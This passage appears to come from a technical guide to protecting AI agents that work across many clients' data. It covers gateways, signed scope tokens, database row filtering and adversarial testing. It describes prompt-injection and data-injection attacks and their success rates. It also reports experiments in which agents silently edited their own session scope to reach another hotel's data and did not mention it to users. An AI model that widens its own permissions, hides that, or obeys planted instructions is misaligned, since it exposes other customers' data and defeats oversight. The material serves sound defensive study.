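Real attempts are not independent, since the judge stopped every attack in 11 of the 17 categories and was much weaker in others. Planted text may also reach the judge through the user's task or the agent's stated reason. Attacks that put instructions in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the 7.06% rate for the rest.

Joos and Pradel also removed the judge and refused everything outside the prepared list. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. A coding agent needs too many different operations for one short fixed list. The script that totals invoices needs only a few, so the accounting firm can write a fixed list for it and do without the judge. The firm would still need its ledger rule, because the operating system has no record of which client an entry in a remote ledger belongs to.

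### Who writes the rules

Progent lets an organisation, a tool's developer and a user each add fixed rules in an order of priority. Neither lower-ranking rules nor rules that a model writes for one task can override a higher-ranking refusal or permission, so a task's rules can't narrow what a higher-ranking rule allows. The accounting firm should therefore use its top-level rules mainly to forbid actions, such as any ledger call for a client other than the one in the session record.

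Within those limits, a model can reasonably write the rules for each task. Shi and colleagues tried several models for this, and attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with all of them. On ASB, rules written by people who knew which tools were trusted cut attack success from 3.9% to zero. The model did worse there because it lacked this information, which people at the company would have.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying heavily on people to write complete and correct rules, and warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver guards against that loosening only if something other than the model decides on expansions. It also compares new rules with the old ones, not with what the user wanted, so it can't correct initial rules that were too broad. A vague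 request such as "deal with my inbox" is likely to produce such rules.

Labels need the same care as rules. Ji and colleagues had a model propose SEAgent's labels and then had people correct them. They suggest that developers and service providers label their own tools where possible, since they know what those tools do. But a developer may have a reason to describe a tool as harmless, so the firm should check the labels of any tool that can change or send its clients' data.

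### When human approval helps and when it becomes routine

Atlassian advises customers to have a person approve any action that changes data. Taken literally, that would mean approving every ledger entry. In the GitHub case, the user's program asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Kim and colleagues warn that users may not know enough to judge an alert or may approve it for convenience.

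The contribution of approval can be written as

attack success = *s* + *qr*

where *s* is the share of attacks that succeed without needing approval, *q* is the share that succeed only if a person approves, and *r* is the chance that the person does. Progent's test with automatic approval sets *r* to 1 and gives 1.0% in total on AgentDojo. With a careful reviewer, attack success fell to zero. Even a person who approved everything would therefore have kept most of Progent's protection. PFI has *s* = 0 in its tests, but Kim and colleagues did not measure *r*, so its result for a careless user could be much worse than zero. None of the three systems' tests measured how ordinary users respond to repeated requests.

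Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The accounting firm could require approval only for a new supplier, an amount over the limit, changed bank details, or a message to an address not on file. Most invoices would then go through without an approval request.

An approval request should show the exact call, the source of each value and the firm's own record for comparison, because planted text can shape any explanation the agent writes. An accountant who sees that an invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file can check the change by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already holds.

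A mistaken approval should not become a permanent rule. SEAgent offers an "Always allow this pattern" option, which creates a lasting exception that overrides the general rules. For the invoice agent, an exception approved in client A's session should cover only client A and expire when the session ends. No approval in that session should open client B's ledger. An accountant who needs that ledger can start a session for client B.

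## Keep one customer's data out of another's session

A rule that confines the accountant's session to client A does little to protect client B's data if the service behind the tool returns it anyway. A 2025 bug at Asana, a project-management software company, showed that this can happen without an attacker.

### The Asana exposure

On 1 May 2025, Asana released an MCP server that let customers query their projects through AI products such as ChatGPT. On 4 June, it found that a bug in the server could show one organisation's data to users in another. The bug appears to have existed since the release, nearly five weeks earlier. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, reports that Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. On 16 June, Asana notified every customer with a user of the server. Asana said nobody had hacked its systems, and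 UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

About 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana notified everyone who had used the server, so that figure probably counts all the organisations at risk rather than only those whose data someone read. The exposed material could include project details, discussions and uploaded files.

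SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, explains that the bug let users reach data in other customers' accounts, but only the types of data their own permissions allowed. It attributes the bug to incomplete access control. A customer's own sandbox and gateway would have helped little, because the data arrived as an ordinary reply to a permitted call.

Evidence for a more recent case is much weaker. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone run code in other customers' sessions of Atlassian's assistant. The entry is a machine-written summary of one Reddit post and includes no confirmation from Atlassian, so it is only a lead to follow up.

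A different flaw in Rovo is better documented. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher used it to extract a private key from a victim's documents after the victim clicked once. Atlassian deployed a fix on 8 July. The attack reached only data that the signed-in victim was allowed to open. That limit protects other companies' data when the victim is an employee of a single company, but an accountant's login may cover dozens of companies, and a similar attack could reach data from all of them.

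### How much one injection can reach

Services with many customers commonly take a customer's identifier as an argument and check whether the user may access that customer's records. Let *p* be the user, E(*p*) the set of customers whose records the user may access, and *t* the customer named in a request. The service returns *t*'s records if *t* is in E(*p*) and refuses otherwise.

*The Stochastic Deputy* gives a formula for what is at risk when a model chooses *t*. Even if the server's check works perfectly, a single successful injection can reach

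Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* in E(*p*)

where Rows(*t*) is the set of customer *t*'s records.

Suppose the accountant is entitled to see the records of 40 clients, each with 5,000 ledger entries, but is working only on client A. The job needs at most 5,000 entries, but the agent can reach all 200,000. The other 195,000 entries, or 97.5% of the total, have nothing to do with the job.

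The number of possible attackers grows in the same way. If each client has 30 different suppliers, the accountant's agent reads text from 1,200 suppliers as it works through all 40 clients. Any of them could try to reach client B's ledger, although only 30 do business with client B.

The paper calls a confused deputy "stochastic" if it has more authority than the current request needs, chooses how to use that authority by a process that can vary between runs, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Because the deputy's choices vary, a series of tests without a failure shows only that failures are rare.

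Filters that detect injected text leave a similar gap. If a filter catches 99% of planted instructions and the firm receives 500 of them in a year, about five will get through, and each could reach all 40 ledgers. The researchers still recommend filters, but only in addition to a fixed limit on what the agent can reach.

### Take the client out of the tool call

Their remedy starts with the tool itself. At the accounting firm, the change could look like this:

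```
Before:  get_entries(client, month)
After:   get_entries(month)
```

The model can no longer choose a client, even if the supplier's invoice contains instructions to do so. If it adds a client argument anyway, the server rejects the call because the tool has no such argument. This follows the same idea as Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the session holds the right to only one ledger.

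Builders have to look for arguments that identify a client indirectly. A tool that opens entries by number has no client argument, but entry 8841 may belong to client B. A search tool may accept client B's name as a search term. The service behind the tool therefore also has to restrict results to the session's client.

To do so, it needs a reliable record of the session's scope, meaning the customers whose data the session may use. The researchers take the scope from a signed token. An identity provider, the service that handles logins, writes the permitted customers into the token and signs it with a private key. The tool server checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone adds client B to the token without the private key, the check fails and the server refuses the request.

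The server must ignore any scope that arrives by another route. In the hotel-management system the researchers studied, a proxy removes every header in which a caller states its own identity. The researchers sent the live system seven kinds of bad request, including one with no token, one with an unsigned token and one with a widened list of customers, and it refused them all. They did not send a valid token, so the test covers only refusals.

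Software can also misread a genuine token. An early version of the hotel system accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic or Devanagari, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so several permissions that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel. The current version accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

A token also has to belong to the person making the request. Huang and colleagues found that many MCP servers reuse an earlier caller's authorisation. Even if such a server enforces scopes correctly, it will apply the earlier caller's scope to the current caller's request.

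### Apply the limit in the database

A tool without a client argument can still leak data if its programmer forgets to restrict its query to the current client. A server with 30 tools that each read 20 tables has 600 places where someone could make this mistake. The faulty query returns other clients' records along with the right ones, without an error. SANS's description of the Asana flaw is consistent with this kind of mistake.

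Row-level security moves the restriction into the database. An administrator writes a policy for each table, and the tool server attaches the verified scope to its database connection. When a tool requests November's entries, the database adds the condition that they belong to client A. The policy should also cover writes, since the invoice agent adds entries.

PostgreSQL and SQL Server, two widely used database systems, have this feature built in, but MySQL, which the hotel system uses, does not. The researchers designed a substitute in which the tools' database account can read only filtered views of the tables. If a tool tries to read a table directly, the database returns an error. The substitute is weaker in one respect, because the application can change the scope after setting it, whereas SQL Server can lock the scope for as long as the connection lasts.

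A team that can't alter its database can send every query through a single module that adds the filter. The hotel system does this in production. Its module accepts only queries it has built, so a tool that submits its own query stops with an error. But the module's database account can read every customer's records, and so can any code that gets a connection without going through the module.

The table compares the two approaches, with median times for users entitled to different numbers of hotels. The database column uses queries in the form the filtered views would need.

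| | Filter in the database | Checkpoint in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the database | A policy or filtered view for each table | None |
| A programmer forgets the filter | The database still applies it | The tool stops with an error |
| Code avoids the normal path | The database filters or refuses the query | The code can read every customer's records |
| Query time for 1 hotel | 186 ms | 1,378 ms |
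| Query time for 3 hotels | 383 ms | 444 ms |
| Query time for 10 hotels | 892 ms | 1,065 ms |
| Query time for 20 hotels | 1,549 ms | 10,117 ms |

The safer approach was also faster at every size where the researchers measured both. Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, the database stopped using its index of hotels for the checkpoint's queries, and the time jumped to about ten seconds. An accountant entitled to see 40 clients' data would be well past that point. The single-hotel result was slow because the database ran that query in another unusual way.

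The researchers trace the jump to the lack of an index covering both the hotel and the marker for deleted records. They could not test adding one because their copy of the database was read-only. Other companies may never see such a jump, but they should check their own indexes because isolation adds the same condition to every query.

How the filter checks a list of customers can matter even more. An index lets the database go straight to one customer's entries. If the filter passes each entry's customer number through a function that searches the list, the database has to scan the whole index. For three hotels, one such query took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. When the researchers turned the list into a small table and matched it against the data, the query took 101 milliseconds. The change helped only on the roughly four fifths of tables that had an index by customer.

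Reusing database connections also trades some safety for speed. The researchers found that opening a new connection for each request took 638 milliseconds, though their private network link probably made it slower. Most services reuse connections to save that time. But a reused connection may still carry the previous user's scope, which leaks data even when every query is correct, much as a shared cache does. The researchers suggest resetting the scope each time a connection passes to a new request, but they have not built this.

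### Records that belong to more than one customer

A filter on one table doesn't restrict the tables a query joins to it. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one customer to another at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of records crossed. Every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

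An accounting firm with one supplier list shared by all its clients would have the same problem, because a query for client A's invoices could return contact details that client B's staff had entered. The hotel system's module therefore filters each table in the query by customer and records every table in its log.

Missing labels cause the opposite problem, because both kinds of filter hide unlabeled records. In one heavily used table, more than three quarters of the records had no hotel attached. Hidden records can't leak, but an agent that totals the remaining ones may give a wrong figure without warning. The firm would need to assign every ledger entry to a client before relying on the filter.

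The hotel system also masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year in everything its tools return, even when the user is allowed to open the record. In a random sample of 500 records, no full telephone number or email address remained. The masking depends on column names, so it would miss a telephone number in a column called "notes".

### The 373-trial experiment

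To measure how much the tool's design matters, the researchers gave agents hotel tasks in which the user was allowed to access three hotels but was working in one. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. Only the tool server held the database credential, and the researchers judged each trial from the server's log instead of the agent's report.

The study compared three designs. In the conventional design, the model named a hotel and the server checked whether the user was entitled to access it. In the redesigned version, the tool had no hotel argument and took the scope from a session record. The prompt-only design used the conventional tool but added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

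In one group of trials, the user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as preparing a comparison. These were the results:

| Design | Trials | Other hotel's data served by the tool | Data obtained by altering the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 41 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 0 | 12 |
| Conventional with a prompt instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

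With the conventional tool, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server allowed every attempt. The agents in the other 15 trials all used GPT-5.6 models and declined to try. With the redesigned tool, no call that named another hotel succeeded.

These requests are an unusual way to test an attack, because the user asked for the data and was entitled to it. The researchers chose them because a model can't reliably tell an honest comparison from a dishonest one. Someone therefore has to decide, before the model receives the request, whether the user is authorized to combine the hotels' data.

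Other trials did include attacks. Some put a false system command in the user's message, and others planted an instruction in a guest note that the tool returned. With the conventional tool, the attacker's instruction succeeded in 46 of 132 trials, or 35%. The averages hide very large differences between models:

| Model | False system command | Instruction in a guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
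| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A firm that switched models could therefore get a very different leak rate without changing its code. Results for one kind of request are also a poor guide to results for another. Claude Opus 5 refused all 26 attacks but fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials where the request gave a business reason. In the redesigned and prompt-only designs, none of 108 attack trials leaked data, but those trials used only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had also refused the attacks with the conventional tool.

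Claude fetched the other hotel's data in 18 of 18 trials without the prompt instruction and in 0 of 18 with it, a better result than the argument against the instruction might suggest. The other 15 trials add little because they used GPT-5.6, which had already declined without the instruction. Even counting all 33 trials, the true failure rate with the instruction could be as high as about 10%. The instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but the security of client B's ledger should not depend on it.

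### Agents that changed their own scope

In 12 of the 56 trials with the redesigned tool, agents got the other hotel's data by changing the session's scope. Gemini did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in one of 13. The agents never mentioned the change in their answers to the user. They could change the scope because the test stored it in an unsigned record that they could write to. The signed token prevents this, because an agent can't produce a valid signature for a wider scope.

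All 12 cases involved agents that could run commands on the machine. The researchers first thought this access might explain the difference between models, so they ran Claude with and without it. Claude did not alter its scope in any of the 15 trials under either condition. Command access makes the change possible, but some models don't attempt it. A builder can control that access more reliably than whether a model will use it.

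The researchers' first monitor caught only five of the 12 cases because it looked for agents that presented a different scope record. In the other seven, the agents had edited their existing record. The monitor found all 12 when it checked the scope in force for each call.

Some agents also used a record from a neighbouring trial, so the server logged their requests under that trial's name. Signing tokens would not prevent this on its own, because a token taken from another trial still has a valid signature. Keeping tokens outside the sandbox guards against this, provided the gateway lets each session use only its own token.

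The experiment also covered only one company's system, and three of the four researchers work for that company. No trial tested an agent against the complete design, which combines the redesigned tool, the signed token and the database filter. The researchers used a local copy, not the live system, to confirm that the database blocks direct access, and they checked the live system's filtering with only one real user's permissions. They did not compare their design with a competing one.

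### Confine the session to the current client

The researchers' formal goal is that everything a session returns should stay within the user's entitlement:

Rows(session) ⊆ Reachable(*p*)

The conventional tool in the experiment also met this goal, because the user was entitled to all three hotels. The 26 reads were failures only by a stricter standard, under which the session may return data for the current job alone. For client A's invoices, that standard is

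Rows(session) ⊆ Rows(A)

The researchers acknowledge that their design does not necessarily confine a session to the one customer the user has in mind. At the accounting firm, if the token lists all 40 clients, a call to `get_entries(month="November")` could return entries for all of them, and the supplier would not need to know client B's name.

For tools that must work on one customer at a time, the researchers suggest a separate tool that lists the user's customers and lets the caller select one. The server then checks the selection against the user's entitlement. As with the keys for stored transcripts, the selection should come from the file the accountant opens, not from the model.

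The harness can then request a token from the identity provider that names the accountant and client A and expires when the session ends. The database filters on client A alone, which is also simpler because it compares each entry with one client instead of a list.

| Clients in the token | Entries that one injection can reach | Suppliers whose text can reach a given client's ledger |
|---|---|---|
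| All 40 | 200,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 90 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 30 |

Some jobs need several clients' data, such as a comparison of costs at three restaurants. The accountant can open a session for those three, with read-only access and no tool that sends messages outside the firm. The agent may still confuse the restaurants or put one restaurant's figures in another's report, so the accountant has to check the report before sending it.

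The log should record the session's client and the filter on each query. The hotel system's log lists the tables a query touched but not the filter it used, so if a user is entitled to see two hotels' data, a query for the wrong hotel looks the same as a query for the right one. With both details, the firm could find any query from client A's session that wasn't limited to client A's entries.

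## Test the assembled system

A database filter can pass all its tests and still leave client B's ledger exposed if someone later adds a tool that uses a different database account. Faults like this come from how components work together, so the accounting firm has to test the agent with every barrier in place. It should use a full copy of the system that contains only invented clients.

### List the paths and plant marker records

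The firm starts by listing every path by which the agent can reach data or cause an action. The list covers tools behind the gateway, local tool servers, the sandbox's network exceptions, the credential broker, shared folders, memory and caches. For each path, the firm names the component that checks it, sends a request along the path and confirms that the component logged a decision. If no decision appears in the log, the path is a gap, even if nobody yet knows how to exploit it. Such lists are easy to get wrong. Son first reported that a gateway covered every path, then found six unprotected ones.

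Next, the firm creates two test clients, A and B, and plants marker records in B's data. A marker is an invented entry that appears nowhere else, such as a supplier with a random string in its name. Each store gets its own marker, so testers can trace a leak to the ledger, the search index or an old transcript. A few markers should have very large amounts, because an agent might add B's entries to a total without naming any supplier, and a large amount would make the total visibly wrong.

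The test user must be entitled to see both clients. Otherwise the ordinary entitlement check will refuse every request for B, and the test will never reach the barriers that confine a session to one client.

### Send forbidden calls without the model

Testers then send forbidden calls directly to the gateway, the broker and the ledger service, using the credentials of a session for client A. They request client B's ledger, one of B's entries by number, and A's ledger with an expired token or one from another session. They send a permitted call alongside each forbidden one, because forbidden calls also fail when the service has crashed.

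Testing without the model matters because a cautious model may never make the forbidden call, so a missing check can go unnoticed. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, cited the case as an example of an agent reaching its goal in a way its user had not approved. The booking system evidently accepted both changes, and a tester could have discovered this by making two calls directly to the system.

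Testers should write each forbidden request in several ways, because a check may recognise only the obvious form. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran four checks of increasing strictness on 33 variants of forbidden calls, without a model:

| Check | Variants it would let through |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
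| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a rule for confidential data | 1 |

The simple and hardened argument checks performed equally well against attackers who didn't vary their arguments. In a simulation, an attacker who tried different variants beat the simple checks within 25 attempts in 85% of cases and the hardened ones in 31%. Testing only one version of each call would not have revealed that difference.

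### Judge the result from server records

A trial fails if a marker from client B appears in client A's session or in outgoing traffic, or if a server carries out a forbidden action. Testers can check for these failures in the logs of the ledger service, the database and the network proxy. The agent's own account is poor evidence, since the agents that changed their scope in the 373-trial hotel experiment never mentioned it.

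The judge should also be independent of the barriers. Aljumaily and colleagues used a program that compares each completed action with what the user's request authorised, without input from the defence under test. If the judge relied on the gateway's own verdict, a call that the gateway misclassified would count as a success. A second language model is also a risky judge, since planted text can mislead it.

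### Turn off one barrier at a time

The firm now repeats the attacks on the test copy with all barriers off, to check that the attacks can succeed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that no attack succeeded against their small model in AgentDojo's office setting, even without a defence. The absence of successful attacks with a defence was therefore no evidence that the defence worked. Testers can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script that always makes the tool calls the attacker wants.

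While the script runs, testers turn off one barrier at a time. When the gateway's client rule is off, the database filter should still withhold B's entries. If B's marker appears, that path had only one working barrier. They can also find a barrier that does nothing, because turning it off changes no result even when the others are off too.

The firm should repeat the procedure after any change to the model, a tool, a rule or the underlying software. Direct calls take seconds, so they can run automatically before every release. Trials with the real model take more resources, but they are still needed when the model changes, because a new model may behave very differently under the same attack.

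### What a clean result proves

Suppose each trial has probability *p* of failing, and *n* independent trials produce no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. For 15 trials it gives 20%, while the exact bound is 18%.

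| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 20% | about 20,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 1 |

Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 100 failures for a service that handles 100,000 such requests. The firm would need 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

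Those trials also have to be independent, but repeated attempts at the same attack often aren't. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others. A tester therefore learns more from 300 different attacks than from ten attacks repeated 30 times each.

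The formula suits a model because a model's output varies between runs. A fixed rule in the gateway returns the same result for the same call every time, so testers need to try different calls, different session states and simultaneous requests instead of repeating calls.

### When two barriers fail together

Suppose the gateway wrongly passes 1% of forbidden requests and the database filter wrongly answers 1%. It is tempting to multiply the rates and expect both to fail on 0.01% of requests, or 10 in 100,000. The correct formula is

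P(both fail) = P(gateway fails) × P(filter fails, given that the gateway has failed)

The last term equals the filter's ordinary 1% only if the two barriers fail independently.

Two barriers don't fail independently if both take the client's identity from the same session record. Suppose each barrier fails on 1% of requests, and half of those failures happen because the record names the wrong client. Both barriers then fail together on at least 0.5% of requests, or about 500 in 100,000, instead of the 10 in 100,000 expected if they failed independently. A shared password or administrator account can also make both barriers fail together, as the package service did when it gave OpenAI's sandboxes a common way out.

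Barriers can also overlap so much that a second one adds little. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding two prompt-injection defences to the strictest monitor cut the success rate of a single disguised attack from 4% to 0.3%. Against a fully compromised model, which ignores such defences, the success rate stayed at 23%. With the defences added, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 93% instead of 98%. Requiring human approval for the most serious actions made no difference to attacks, because the monitor already blocked all of those actions.

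The firm can estimate the last term in the formula by sending the filter only the requests that get past the gateway. If too few get past, the firm can turn the gateway off and treat the filter's result as a rough estimate.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The upper bound of 3/*n* applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can look for different ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences by searching for such attacks. Their automated attacks tried a text against the defence, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

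| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

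Meta SecAlign had seemed promising in the AgentDyn tests. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Some attackers had more help than a supplier would have, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt. But the human attackers often had little feedback and still succeeded in every scenario they were given.

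Models have improved since then, and so have automated attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 cooperating agents search for injections in 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in all 100 scenarios, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 3%. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320, so the 3% bound held only for the weaker attacker.

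These rates don't predict how often an attacker would steal a ledger. The researchers used harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement, which a model has less reason to refuse. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model.

### Have architectural defences faced the same test?

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested included no architectural ones, such as separate contexts, sandboxes or gateways with fixed access rules. Researchers have since begun to test such designs, but with weaker attackers or attacks that do not adapt during the test.

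Narisetty and colleagues adapted an attack to trick the model that writes Progent's rules into permitting a harmful call. Averaged over three runs with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tried only one handwritten attack, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to 27%.

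A new kind of attack caused more trouble. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted text that imitates trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, instead of giving an instruction. The agent continues with the user's task but uses false information. They ran 108 such attacks on an extended AgentDojo with GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
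|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against each of these systems, so testing only those would have revealed almost no problems. Strict mode reduced task completion to 36.5%, from 86.5% without a defence. With ordinary policies, CaMeL failed partly because a bug removed the label marking a value as untrusted when the quarantined model extracted it. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

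A planted invoice could use the same method to make the agent enter a false supplier or amount, but it could not change which client the gateway expects.

Adapting a design can also remove its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) applied versions of CaMeL and Progent to agents that write free-form commands instead of structured tool calls. In 200 cases for each model and defence, neither version measurably reduced attacks. The result applies only to those adaptations, but it is a good reason to test the installed system rather than rely on the original paper's figures.

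Developers have started testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026), which examines what caused each tool call, gives the attacker a description of the defence and 200 attempts per case. The accounting firm could allow its testers a similar number of attempts and show them the gateway's rules, since a real attacker may learn those rules.

### What official guidance asks for

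The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA, the UK's NCSC and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. Much of it is too general to pass or fail, such as the advice to validate that a system has understood the user's intent. Several recommendations do translate into tests:

| Recommendation | Test at the accounting firm |
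|---|---|
| Check authorisation for each request | Withdraw the accountant's access during a session and repeat a call that worked before |
| Replace lasting credentials with ones that expire when the job ends | Reuse a token after the session closes |
| Refuse agents and keys missing from a trusted register | Connect with a valid but unregistered key |
| Stop agents from changing their own privileges | Try to widen the session's scope from inside the sandbox |
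| Give agents no write access to logs | Try to alter an old log entry |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Send such a call and confirm that it waits |

The approval test confirms that the gateway holds the call, but it doesn't test whether the reviewer will make the right decision. The agencies also recommend regularly assessing whether agents can bypass safeguards, but warn that current evaluation methods are immature and may miss critical problems. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so using an agent to write in clients' ledgers goes beyond their advice even if it passes every test above.

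In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised operators to have a way to interrupt or halt agents. The firm can test this by stopping a session during a long upload and timing how long the traffic takes to stop. The UK NCSC's interim guidance calls for a layered sandbox. Testers can check the sandbox's settings automatically and repeat the harmless-file test.

OWASP (2025), a community project on software security, lists threats rather than requirements in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The threats include hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges. A firm can use the list to find kinds of attack that its tests miss, but testing for every threat on the list does not show how often the system will fail.

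NIST, the US standards institute, is developing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. The overlays could help a firm add agent tests to its existing security audits.

### What a formal proof could add

A test tries some calls, while a formal proof can cover every call a program might receive. For the gateway, the firm might want to prove that for every session *s* and call *c*,

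Permit(*s*, *c*) ⇒ client(*c*) = client(*s*)

The property to prove is that the gateway permits a call only if the call and the session are for the same client. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small makes this proof more practical. The proof would hold for any call the model could produce, so it would not need to predict the model's behavior.

The proof would still depend on assumptions. Every call must pass through the gateway, the session record must name the right client, and the ledger service must interpret a client number as the gateway does. The running program must also match the one in the proof, and the operating system and hardware must work correctly. CaMeL's lost label is an example of code that departs from its design.

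Systems that track where data came from also depend on the original labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues found no system in their survey that fully specified how to assign those labels.

The path list and the direct calls test several of these assumptions. The marker records are still needed, because a proof about the gateway would not rule out a ledger service that answers a permitted request for client A with client B's entries.
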